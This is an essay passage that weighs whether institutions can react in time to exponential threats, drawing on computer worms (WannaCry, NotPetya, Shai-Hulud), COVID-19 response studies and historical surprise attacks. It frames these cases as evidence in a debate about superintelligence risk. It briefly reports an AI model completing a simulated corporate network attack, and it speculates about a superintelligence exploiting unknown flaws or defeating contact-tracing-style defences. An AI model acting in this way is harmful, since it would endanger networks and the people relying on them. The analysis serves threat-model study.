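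The Slammer researchers concluded that defences against fast worms had to be automatic. Bradner doubted that even a highly automated response would be quick enough against a well-designed attack. He thought safety depended on Microsoft writing software without exploitable flaws and on an update process that people trusted, and he found this depressing.

### WannaCry and the web address

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks the files on a computer and demands payment to unlock them. It struck on Friday 12 May 2017 and hit hospitals in England particularly hard, though it wasn't aimed at the National Health Service (NHS). Two accounts of that day show how an institution and an individual responded. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) follows the health service. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) is by Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher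 who writes as MalwareTech and was on his week off.

| UK time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 am | The worm begins to spread |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, report problems |
| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team hears of the attack |
| About 2:30 pm | Hutchins returns from lunch, obtains a copy of the worm and soon registers a web address that it tries to contact |
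| 4 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
| 6:23 pm | Hutchins asks an employee to examine the worm's code, and then learns that the address has stopped it |
| 6:45 pm | The health service settles that NHS England will lead the response |

Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to connect to an unregistered address and shut down if it succeeded. Hutchins did not know this when he registered the address. The employee first told him that registering it had set off the ransomware on everyone's machines. He then ran the worm twice, once with the address reachable and once without, and only the second run locked his files.

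It was luck that registering the address stopped the worm, but the registration itself was routine. Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to trace infected machines, and Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that somebody was bound to register this one. Hutchins suspected that the worm's creators had meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, and had done it badly. He also warned that nothing prevented them from removing the check and trying again.

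WannaCry is the only one of the four worms that a person stopped while it still had plenty of machines to infect. That is some evidence against the claim that people always react too late. But stopping it depended on an attacker's mistake, and the worm had already been spreading for more than five hours.

The health service's own response was slower, and parts of it did damage. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally, so hospitals did not know whom to call, and some rang the police. At least 80 of the 236 trusts in England suffered disruption, though the worm had locked computers at only 34. Some of the others had received no central advice, so they shut down their email and other systems themselves, which made them harder to advise. Staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones, which worked well.

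NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The attack would have reached further if the address had not been registered, since another 21 trusts later showed signs of trying to contact it. Some of those trusts, however, may have been checking their own security.

### Why owners leave known flaws open

NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had emailed trusts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. Between March and May it issued 39 such alerts, about three a week. An IT department that read them all could not know which flaw criminals would use next, and acting on each alert meant immediate work for protection that would probably never be needed.

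A patch can break other programs, so a careful department tests it first. Installing it often means restarting machines that people are using. Scientific American's *WannaCry Report Shows NHS Chiefs Knew of Security Danger* asks whether a receptionist should wait for Windows to finish updating at the start of the day or help the patients. For any one receptionist on any one morning, helping the patients is probably the right choice.

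Some owners can't install the patch at all. Many MRI scanners ran on Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Hospitals could not update the scanners themselves and relied on the manufacturers, whose support was often poor. But old equipment explains only a little of the damage, because most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available.

Other owners don't know they have anything to patch. The number of machines spreading Code Red in August 2001 rose at about 8 am local time and fell as people went home, although the worm infected web servers, which normally run all night. Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office computers whose users had no idea they were running a web server. Slammer's victims may also have been unaware of the database software it attacked, because that software came inside other companies' products.

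Owners also suffer only part of the harm their neglect causes. An infected machine attacks other people's machines, and its owner may notice nothing. The usual remedy is for an authority to inspect systems and make owners fix them, but before the attack NHS Digital had inspected only 88 of the 236 trusts. None had passed, and it had no power to make them fix anything. The Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had followed its advice.

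The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between the quality of a trust's leadership and whether it was infected. Inspectors had rated leadership as inadequate at 12% of infected trusts and 7% of the rest, but with only 34 infected trusts, that is a difference of a couple of organisations. Size seems to have mattered more. About two thirds of the infected trusts employed more staff than the typical trust, and some blamed mergers that had left them with many versions of Windows.

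Institutions that had ignored warnings for weeks patched quickly once they had seen the damage. Within hours of the attack, the health service introduced the check it had lacked, telling trusts to confirm by midnight that day that they had installed the patch. By Sunday evening 3,486 family doctors' practices, 44% of the total, had the patch, though some may have installed it earlier. Code Red also prompted computer owners to patch quickly when it returned in August 2001.

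This pattern supports the claim that people could have protected themselves, since no technical obstacle prevented it. It gives much less reason to expect that they would do so before a superintelligence attacked. The owners who patched after Code Red had survived it and could learn from it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the decisive test comes only once, the motive that worked best in 2001 and 2017, experience of an attack, would come too late.

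### When an update carries the worm

NotPetya struck six weeks after WannaCry and used the same flaw, so it should have been the easiest of the four to prevent. It caused more damage than WannaCry because it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. A single unpatched computer could therefore expose a network that was otherwise up to date.

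The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, had hidden NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting package. Companies that filed taxes in Ukraine installed it when they updated the package. About 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to the security firm ESET, cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). NotPetya also spread through the internal networks of multinational companies to offices far from Ukraine.

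The Danish shipping company Maersk was one of NotPetya's victims. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he said would normally take six months, as ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports. Maersk had essentially no IT in the meantime, but the volume it shipped fell by only 20%, according to CIO Dive. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Other firms recovered more slowly, including Reckitt Benckiser, the maker of Dettol and Durex, which had trouble with manufacturing and shipping for up to two months. Early estimates of the cost to companies exceeded $1.2 billion, and the White House spoke of billions of dollars of damage across three continents.

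Maersk's recovery is the best evidence here of what people can do after a worm has spread too quickly for them to stop it. They can go back to paper and telephones, and rebuild faster than anyone would have planned for. But NotPetya didn't react to the rebuilding. An adaptive opponent could have attacked the new machines as staff connected them, or targeted the people organising the work.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread mainly through software updates, appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public registry from which programmers download shared JavaScript code. It stole the login credentials of developers who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintained. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second version in November spread further, and within days stolen data had appeared in more than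 25,000 code repositories.

Worms of this kind make it harder to follow the usual advice to install every update at once. Doing so protects against worms like WannaCry, but it also puts a user among the first to receive a worm like Shai-Hulud. Some developers now wait several days before accepting new package versions so that others have time to find malicious code. This delay also leaves known flaws open longer. Developers can make an exception for urgent security fixes, but attackers then have a reason to disguise infected updates as urgent fixes.

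### How fast attackers move now

The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has shrunk. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that it averaged 63 days for flaws that attackers exploited in 2018 and 2019, and five days for those exploited in 2023. Owners do not seem to have become much quicker at fixing flaws. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2001 the owners of servers infected by Code Red took about six weeks to patch half of them, though the two measures are not the same.

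Attackers also move through networks faster than they used to. The security firm CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first machine they break into to a second one. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case it saw in 2025 took 27 seconds. A company whose security staff need an hour to assess an alert is already too slow for the average criminal, even without a superintelligence. These figures come from cases that security firms investigate, and those firms sell faster detection, but the trend is the same across several measures.

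AI systems can now carry out long attacks on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring the network to taking full control, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In tests it published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no staff defending the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result doesn't show how the model would fare against a company that notices intruders. However, networks with unpatched machines and nobody on duty are not unusual targets.

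### Flaws that nobody has patched

The case for preparation relies heavily on the age of the patch, shown in the second-last column of the table at the start. Those ages don't generalize to all computer attacks, because the people who wrote these four worms all used flaws that someone else had already revealed. WannaCry and NotPetya relied on an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released its patch the month before. If criminals had had the tool in February, even the most diligent hospital would have had no patch to install.

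Attackers often do have such a head start. Mandiant identified 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited, 97 of them before a patch existed. These figures count flaws, not victims, and attackers tend to use a secret flaw sparingly because wide use leads to its discovery. A superintelligence that could find new flaws itself would have less reason to be sparing. It would not need to wait for a disclosure or a leak, so the weeks and months in the table would disappear, and defenders could only start reacting once an attack began.

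Some preparation works even when nobody knows about the flaw. According to the National Audit Office, NHS trusts that had managed their internet-facing firewalls properly would have kept WannaCry out whether or not they had installed the patch. The firewall would have blocked a kind of traffic that outsiders had no reason to send, so the worm could not have reached the flaw from the internet. Removing unused web servers from office computers would have protected them from Code Red, and most networks could have blocked the channel Slammer used with little disruption. An ordinary IT department could have taken any of these measures before anyone had found the flaws.

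They protect least where outsiders must be able to connect. A public web server has to accept traffic from strangers, and an attack on an unknown flaw in it can look like an ordinary request. NotPetya got around the same kind of barrier by using real passwords, and Shai-Hulud did so by using real developers' accounts.

Defenders could also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, as Barak suggested. That would restore some of the lost time, since a company that finds a flaw in its own software can write a patch before anyone attacks. But the patch then has to reach the scanners that hospitals cannot update, the web servers that their owners have forgotten, and an IT department that already gets three alerts a week. If AI finds thousands of flaws, that department will get far more alerts, and installing the patches may take longer than finding the flaws did.

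## Pandemics: late action and prior preparation

The Slammer worm reached almost every vulnerable machine before anyone could decide how to respond, whereas COVID-19 gave governments weeks. COVID-19 is also the best-measured case of human institutions facing an exponentially growing threat. Because governments had time for every step of a decision cycle, the records show where the time went and how much prior preparation helped.

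### From Wuhan to the first lockdowns

Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), a review the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wrote at the request of World Health Organization (WHO) member states.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia |
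| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus passes from person to person |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to declare an emergency, and Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China |
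| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 known cases in 114 countries |
| 16 March | The British government advises people to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 23 March | The British government orders a lockdown |

WHO heard of the outbreak within a day of the Wuhan notices, from Taiwan's disease control agency, a public website that collects disease reports, and its own office in China. Interpreting the reports took about three weeks. WHO told governments early on that the virus might pass between people, but the Independent Panel thinks it should have told them to assume that it did until proven otherwise. The Panel also thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency on 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one.

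The longest delay came after the declaration, which was the highest alarm WHO could raise. Most governments did little until March, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". About 37,000 of the cases known on 11 March were outside China, which means that known cases outside China had doubled about every five days since the declaration. At that pace, the outbreak would have grown about threefold during WHO's eight days of hesitation and almost 300-fold in the 39 days between the declaration and Italy's lockdown. Wider testing explains some of the growth, but the second delay clearly did more harm.

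Governments that decided to act often lacked the equipment. In early February 2020, WHO warned that orders for masks and protective suits would take four to six months to fill. Stockpiles need continued funding to stay useful, and those from the 2009 influenza pandemic had run down. By April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies.

The Panel compared 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early fared much better than those that waited. But it chose the countries partly for their good or bad results and judged their decisions with hindsight, as it admits, so estimating the harm caused by delay takes a different method.

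### Rerunning the American spring

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, used a counterfactual simulation, which replays events with one thing changed. Their method had four steps:

1. They built a model of 3,142 American counties, in which people commute and travel, catch the virus, and infect others whether or not a test ever records their case.
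2. They fitted it to the real epidemic. For each day from 21 February to 3 May, a computer adjusted the transmission rates until the simulation matched the reported cases and deaths.
3. They ran the model again from 21 February, but on 8 March they switched to the transmission rates that they had estimated for 15 March onwards. The country thus did everything it really did, a week early.
4. They counted the cases and deaths up to 3 May and compared them with the real totals.

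The quantity that changes between runs is the average number of people one case infects, which in the model is

$$R_0 = \beta D\,[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\mu]$$

The team estimated that, before the restrictions, a recorded case infected 0.95 others a day (β), people stayed infectious for 3.6 days (*D*), tests recorded 8% of infections (α), and an unrecorded case was 0.64 times as infectious as a recorded one (μ). With these estimates, each case infected about 2.3 others.

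Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* estimates that acting one week earlier would have prevented 32,335 deaths nationally, or 49% of those reported by 3 May, and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 91%. In the New York area, the figures were 78% and 97%. The national estimate for one week was 54% in an earlier draft.

The model also shows why officials who wait for deaths to rise act late. On average, a death appeared in the statistics about 16 days after the person became infectious. If an epidemic doubles every three days, as it did in Europe, it grows about fortyfold in that time.

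The simulation assumes that Americans would have changed their behaviour as much on 8 March as they did a week later, when the news was much worse. It also shifts everything that reduced transmission together, whether the cause was a legal order, official advice or fear. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins, in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, thought this limited its usefulness, and that the results applied mainly to densely populated cities. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* modelled the epidemic in 2021 and found that neither restrictions nor people's own precautions would have been enough alone. If precautions depend on how frightening the epidemic looks, a government that acts early gets less help from the public.

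Pei and colleagues call their scenarios idealised and point out that uncertainty, economic worries and administration all slow real decisions. Their study therefore estimates the harm caused by the delay, but does not establish whether any government could have acted sooner.

### The British estimate of 23,000 deaths

The same kind of calculation caused a public dispute in Britain. In November 2025 the official inquiry into the pandemic concluded that the country's four governments had often done "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Using a model by Imperial College London, it estimated that a lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

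In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the inquiry had presented the figure. In a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator said the inquiry's summary had overstated the figure's certainty by saying that modelling "established" it. The regulator also said the 23,000 was not an estimate of what an earlier lockdown alone would have done. Neil Ferguson, who had given the inquiry the evidence, confirmed that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded the first point in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. On the second, he said the inquiry's conclusion about timing rested on all its evidence and not on one model. His answer supports the conclusion that earlier action would have saved many lives, but it does not defend the 23,000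 figure.

A separate model of England also moved both sets of measures earlier. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* puts confirmed cases by 1 June at about 158,000 with the real dates, 41,000 if both sets had begun a week earlier and 10,500 if they had begun two weeks earlier. Each week of earlier action divides the total by about 3.9, as a doubling time of three and a half days would. Agreement between such models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all assume that the epidemic would have kept growing exponentially until the measures began.

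Critics dispute that assumption. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3%. But that figure compares legal orders with official recommendations, while the Imperial model changed both, so the two numbers measure different effects. UnHerd also cites a study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a country with a worse outbreak has more reason to lock down early.

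The date of the peak is better evidence. British deaths peaked on 10 April, five to ten days earlier than policymakers had expected, according to Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025). That was 18 days after the lockdown began on 23 March. People who died of COVID-19 typically did so three weeks or more after infection, so infections had probably started to fall before the lockdown. If so, advice and people's own caution caused much of the effect that the inquiry's summary credited to the lockdown. Timing would still be just as important, since the same caution a week earlier would also have prevented deaths. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry itself thought voluntary steps before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

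Restrictions also had costs that these models leave out. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that they cost far more per year of life saved than the £30,000 the health service usually accepts for a new drug, and that the economic damage may itself shorten lives. This argument is about how much to do, and it applies less to cheap early steps such as testing travellers than to closing a country.

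### Whether preparedness scores predicted anything

In October 2019, two months before the Covid-19 outbreak, the first Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in 2020.

An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index, and a second set of scores based on expert visits, with deaths up to July 2020. Better-scoring countries had recorded slightly more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship reversed over time in the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and found no meaningful link between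 preparedness scores and either infection rates or deaths per infection. But Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths after adjusting for age and for unrecorded deaths. Ledesma and others had reached a similar result in 2023 using excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year.

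| Study | Period | What it measured | Better-scoring countries had |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* | To July 2020 | Recorded deaths | Slightly more (*r* = 0.31) |
| Goldschmidt | Early in the pandemic | Recorded deaths | More (*r* = 0.52) |
| Goldschmidt | To July 2021 | Recorded deaths | Fewer (*r* = −0.55) |
| Bollyky and colleagues | To September 2021 | Estimated infections, and deaths per infection | No clear difference |
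| Ledesma and colleagues | The pandemic's death toll | Deaths adjusted for age and under-recording | Fewer |

Much of the disagreement comes from how countries count deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country records every COVID-19 death and reports 100 per 100,000 people, while a badly prepared one records a quarter of its deaths and reports 50. The badly prepared country has lost 200 per 100,000, twice as many as the other, but its reported rate is half as high. Such gaps occurred in practice. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* uses *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths, which put Russia, Mexico and several other countries above the United States, although the United States was known for its high official toll.

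Age matters as much. A 75-year-old who caught the virus in 2020 was roughly ten times as likely to die as a 55-year-old, and high-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations. They also have busy airports, so the virus reached many of them first, which is why the early comparisons looked worst. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* attributes most of the puzzle to these three causes.

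Bollyky and colleagues had already allowed for age and for missed infections, so the remaining difference needs another explanation. They examined infections and deaths per infection separately, and preparation might reduce each by too little to detect but still noticeably reduce total deaths. Countries with high scores are also wealthier, and wealth buys hospital beds and vaccines whatever the score. Their finding about trust has held up better. They estimated that the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted one another as much as Danes do, assuming that trust caused the lower infection rates.

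Even in the favourable studies, a well-prepared country could still do badly, since a correlation of −0.55 means that the score accounts for about 30% of the variation between countries. The index mostly recorded whether a country had laws, laboratories and plans, and could not measure whether its government would use them in time. The Independent Panel notes that the United States, which ranked first overall, scored zero for public confidence in government.

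### Tests and laws in place before the virus

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January 2020, and both authorised their first test on 4 February. The South Korean test came from a private company that could make it in large numbers. The American test came from the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a faulty component made many of the first kits unusable. Other American laboratories had their own tests but needed permission to use them, and the regulator did not relax that rule until 29 February. By early March South Korea had tested more than 100,000 people, while American laboratories had tested a few thousand.

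The difference goes back to 2015, when a single traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to South Korea. It spread through crowded hospitals while the government declined to name them. According to the Independent Panel, 38 people died and the country lost $2.6 billion in tourism. Parliament then gave contact tracers the power to use phone locations and card payments, and the government created a way to approve tests quickly in an emergency. Because that procedure already existed in January 2020, officials could call in the test makers within a week of the first case. The tracing powers also reduced privacy, since the authorities published patients' movements in enough detail for neighbours to recognise some of the patients.

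After the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), Taiwan set up a permanent command centre and revised its law on infectious diseases. On 31 December 2019, the day its disease control agency wrote to WHO, officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. The government restricted mask exports in January, before most countries knew they would need masks. By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths among more than 23 million people, without a national lockdown.

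Both countries still had to detect the virus and decide what to do, but their preparation made those steps quicker. In Britain, by contrast, containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but scientific advisers didn't recommend a change of policy because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread, as the BBC's health editor Hugh Pym reported. More testing would have shown how far it had spread.

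Experience of an earlier outbreak was not enough to contain COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which then founded a national public health agency and came fifth in the 2019 index. Canada still recorded more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, about 400 per million people, compared with fewer than 20 per million in South Korea. Geography also helped Taiwan, which is an island, and South Korea, whose only land border is closed. Island states without a sizable SARS outbreak, such as New Zealand, also contained the virus, so geographic isolation probably explains some of the success credited to laws and agencies.

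### Exercises whose lessons stayed on paper

Britain had also rehearsed. In October 2016 about 950 people from government, the health service and local authorities took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. It began in the seventh week of the imagined outbreak, so it tested how the country would cope with mass illness but not how it might stop the spread. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 lessons, and by June 2020 the government had fully acted on eight of them, according to the National Audit Office. Officials had postponed some of the work so that they could prepare for leaving the European Union.

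A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, was closer to the COVID-19 pandemic because it dealt with an imagined outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for a paper on how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak, but Britain went on planning mainly for influenza. In its first report, on preparedness, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) criticised the government for relying on a single strategy from 2011, which was designed for influenza and dealt more with the effects of a pandemic than with preventing its spread.

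The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal agencies and 12 states. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza from China that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Participants could not agree which agency was in charge, states received conflicting advice on closing schools, and the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. All of these problems recurred in 2020. But the draft report is dated October 2019, so the government had only three months to act on it, whereas Britain had three years after Cygnus. Crimson Contagion is therefore better evidence that exercises can find real weaknesses than that governments ignore the findings.

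An unused plan can do harm by reassuring people. The second British report describes "misleading assurances" about readiness and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared, according to *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025). Ministers who believed this had less reason to hurry in February.

### A vaccine designed in two days

The fastest response to the pandemic came from laboratories. Researchers at the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health finalized the design of a vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public and a week before anyone publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people.

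| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| First trials in people | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Further analysis and American authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

The vaccine design was quick because most of the research was already done. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, so that the body would not attack it as an intruder. In 2017 another group worked out how to hold the spike protein of the MERS virus in the shape that antibodies recognise best. The same change to the spike protein worked for the new virus, so researchers needed only its genetic sequence to complete the design.

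By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step can save no more than the time that step takes. Design took two of the 342 days, so a superhuman designer who needed no time at all would have delivered the vaccine two days sooner. Nobody could have learned how well the vaccine worked by reasoning alone, so the large trial gave half of its 30,000 volunteers a placebo and waited for people to catch the virus. The first analysis came after 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group, which means the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. People saved time by running steps in parallel, and the American government paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether they worked.

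About 1.5 million people had died by December 2020, when the first people outside a trial received a vaccine. Distribution then took longer than development. When the Independent Panel reported in 2021, rich countries had secured more than two doses for each inhabitant, but fewer than one in 100 people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

Governments and researchers have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready 100 days after a new threat appears. At the rate COVID-19 spread in Europe before restrictions, cases would double 33 times in 100 days, enough to turn one case into more than eight billion. So even if a vaccine arrived three times as fast, something else would have to slow the disease in the meantime. The method also depends on the threat being similar to one already studied. Scientists have had the genetic sequence of HIV since 1985 and still have no vaccine, because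 the virus changes too quickly inside the body.

### When the virus changed

Taiwan's and South Korea's defences held against early forms of the virus for about two years. Then in 2022 the Omicron variant, which spread much faster, overwhelmed contact tracing. South Korea reported more than 600,000 cases on a single day that March. By the end of the year it had recorded about 32,000 COVID-19 deaths and Taiwan about 15,000, many of them among unvaccinated old people.

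Per million people, that was still about a fifth of the British or American toll. Quick testing and tracing had kept the virus out until most people had some immunity, so neither kind of preparation would have done as well alone. This is the best evidence from the pandemic for the main reply to the argument about superintelligence. People beat an exponential threat where laws, tests and vaccine research were in working order, even though they reacted far more slowly than it grew. Preparation that consisted of scores, strategies and reports made little difference, and governments that relied on it reacted when their hospitals were filling.

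But the virus got past contact tracing by chance mutation. A planner that knew about contact tracing could have looked for the gap in it on the first day. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, but a planner would not have published its own design.

South Korea and Taiwan built their effective preparations after earlier outbreaks had killed dozens of people and frightened millions, just as web server owners patched their machines after Code Red. Researchers had studied the MERS spike because MERS was already killing people. If smaller AI failures come first, as Barak expects, societies might learn from them in the same way, though Canada and Britain also had warnings and did much less in response.

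## Why governments decide slowly in a crisis

Governments have lost time before wars, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, just as most of them lost the month of February 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The causes differ between steps of the decision cycle, and few have much to do with how fast people think.

### Picking out the warning signs

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year when Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that officials had plenty of evidence but could not tell which parts of it mattered. She called the evidence that pointed to the real danger "signals" and the rest "noise". The signals are easy to find after an attack, because everyone then knows which danger was real.

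In late 1941 much of the evidence suggested that Japan would attack somewhere other than Pearl Harbor. Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu exactly where ships lay in the harbour, but it asked about ships in other ports too. On 27 November the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. The army's commander in Hawaii thought sabotage was the main danger, so he had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

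False alarms and innocent explanations also kept officers from acting on warnings in the last hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor. At 6:45 am an American destroyer sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance. The admiral in command had received several false reports of submarines, so he waited for confirmation. At 7:02, 53 minutes before the attack, two soldiers at a radar station saw a large group of aircraft about 130 miles away. The officer they telephoned was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry, so nobody acted on the warning.

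The historian David Kahn disputed Wohlstetter's explanation in 1991. He argued that no intercepted message had ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so the real failure was that the United States had collected too little intelligence. Better spying would have helped if Kahn is right, but if Wohlstetter is right, more information might have made things worse by adding noise.

### Believing the warning

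The political scientist Richard Betts studied the major surprise attacks since the 1930s in *Surprise Attack* (1982). He found that the victims usually had warning but failed to respond to it. Leaders hoped that diplomacy would still work, feared that mobilising would provoke the enemy, or had heard too many false alarms.

Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alarm can slow later decisions. In May the army partly mobilised, at a cost of about $10 million, because it feared an Egyptian attack. No attack came, and the intelligence chief who had doubted the danger gained influence. In the early hours of 6 October, a trusted source warned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The defence minister and the army's chief of staff disagreed about how many reservists to call up, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, settled the argument at about nine in the morning. The attack began at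 about two in the afternoon, when most of the reservists were still on their way.

A simple calculation shows when it is worth responding to a warning. If a response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it pays on average when the probability of an attack is greater than

$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{L}$$

If an attack would do 200 times as much damage as a mobilisation costs, a government should mobilise even when the probability of an attack is only 0.5%. But 199 out of 200 alarms at that level are false. An official who orders repeated unnecessary mobilisations will probably lose their job before the real attack comes, and each false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe. Officials therefore wait for stronger evidence than this calculation requires.

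The problem is worse when the threat is a superintelligence. If *L* is the survival of humanity, then under the formula a government should take drastic action on almost any suspicion, and no government could keep that up for long.

### Deciding through routines and bargaining

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that large organisations mostly follow routines they already have, and that senior officials bargain with one another over what to do. He argued that people miss both when they explain a government's behaviour as if it were one person weighing its options, as they often do. He showed how both shaped the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

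In September 1962, American officials stopped flying U-2 spy planes directly over western Cuba because Soviet anti-aircraft missiles there might shoot one down. On 4 October they decided that they needed a flight after all, but it took place ten days later. According to Allison, the air force and the Central Intelligence Agency spent much of that time arguing about whose pilots should fly. Cloud over Cuba also caused several days of the delay. The photographs showed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles on the island.

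President John F. Kennedy saw evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. His advisers had argued over whether to blockade the island or bomb it. The air force could not promise that bombing would destroy every missile, which made a limited air strike less attractive. Comparing the two options would have taken far less than six days. Most of the time went on finding out what each organisation could do and persuading enough senior people to agree.

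### Coordinating on 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission documented a failure to coordinate when it investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 minute by minute. Air defence that morning depended on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which directed civil aircraft, and NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command that defended the airspace.

At the time of the September 11 attacks, the US government had a procedure for sending fighter aircraft after a hijacked airliner. An air traffic controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the news up to FAA headquarters. A coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for fighters, and the command centre would ask the office of the secretary of defence. If the office agreed, the order would go down through NORAD to the pilots, who were to follow the airliner from five miles behind.

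The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* reports that the hijacking procedure assumed the aircraft would be easy to identify, there would be time to go through the chain of command, and the hijackers would not use the aircraft as a weapon. All three assumptions were wrong. On three of the four flights, the hijackers turned off the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers.

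| Flight | FAA staff first suspected a hijacking | NORAD heard | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, and only that it was missing | 9:38 |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

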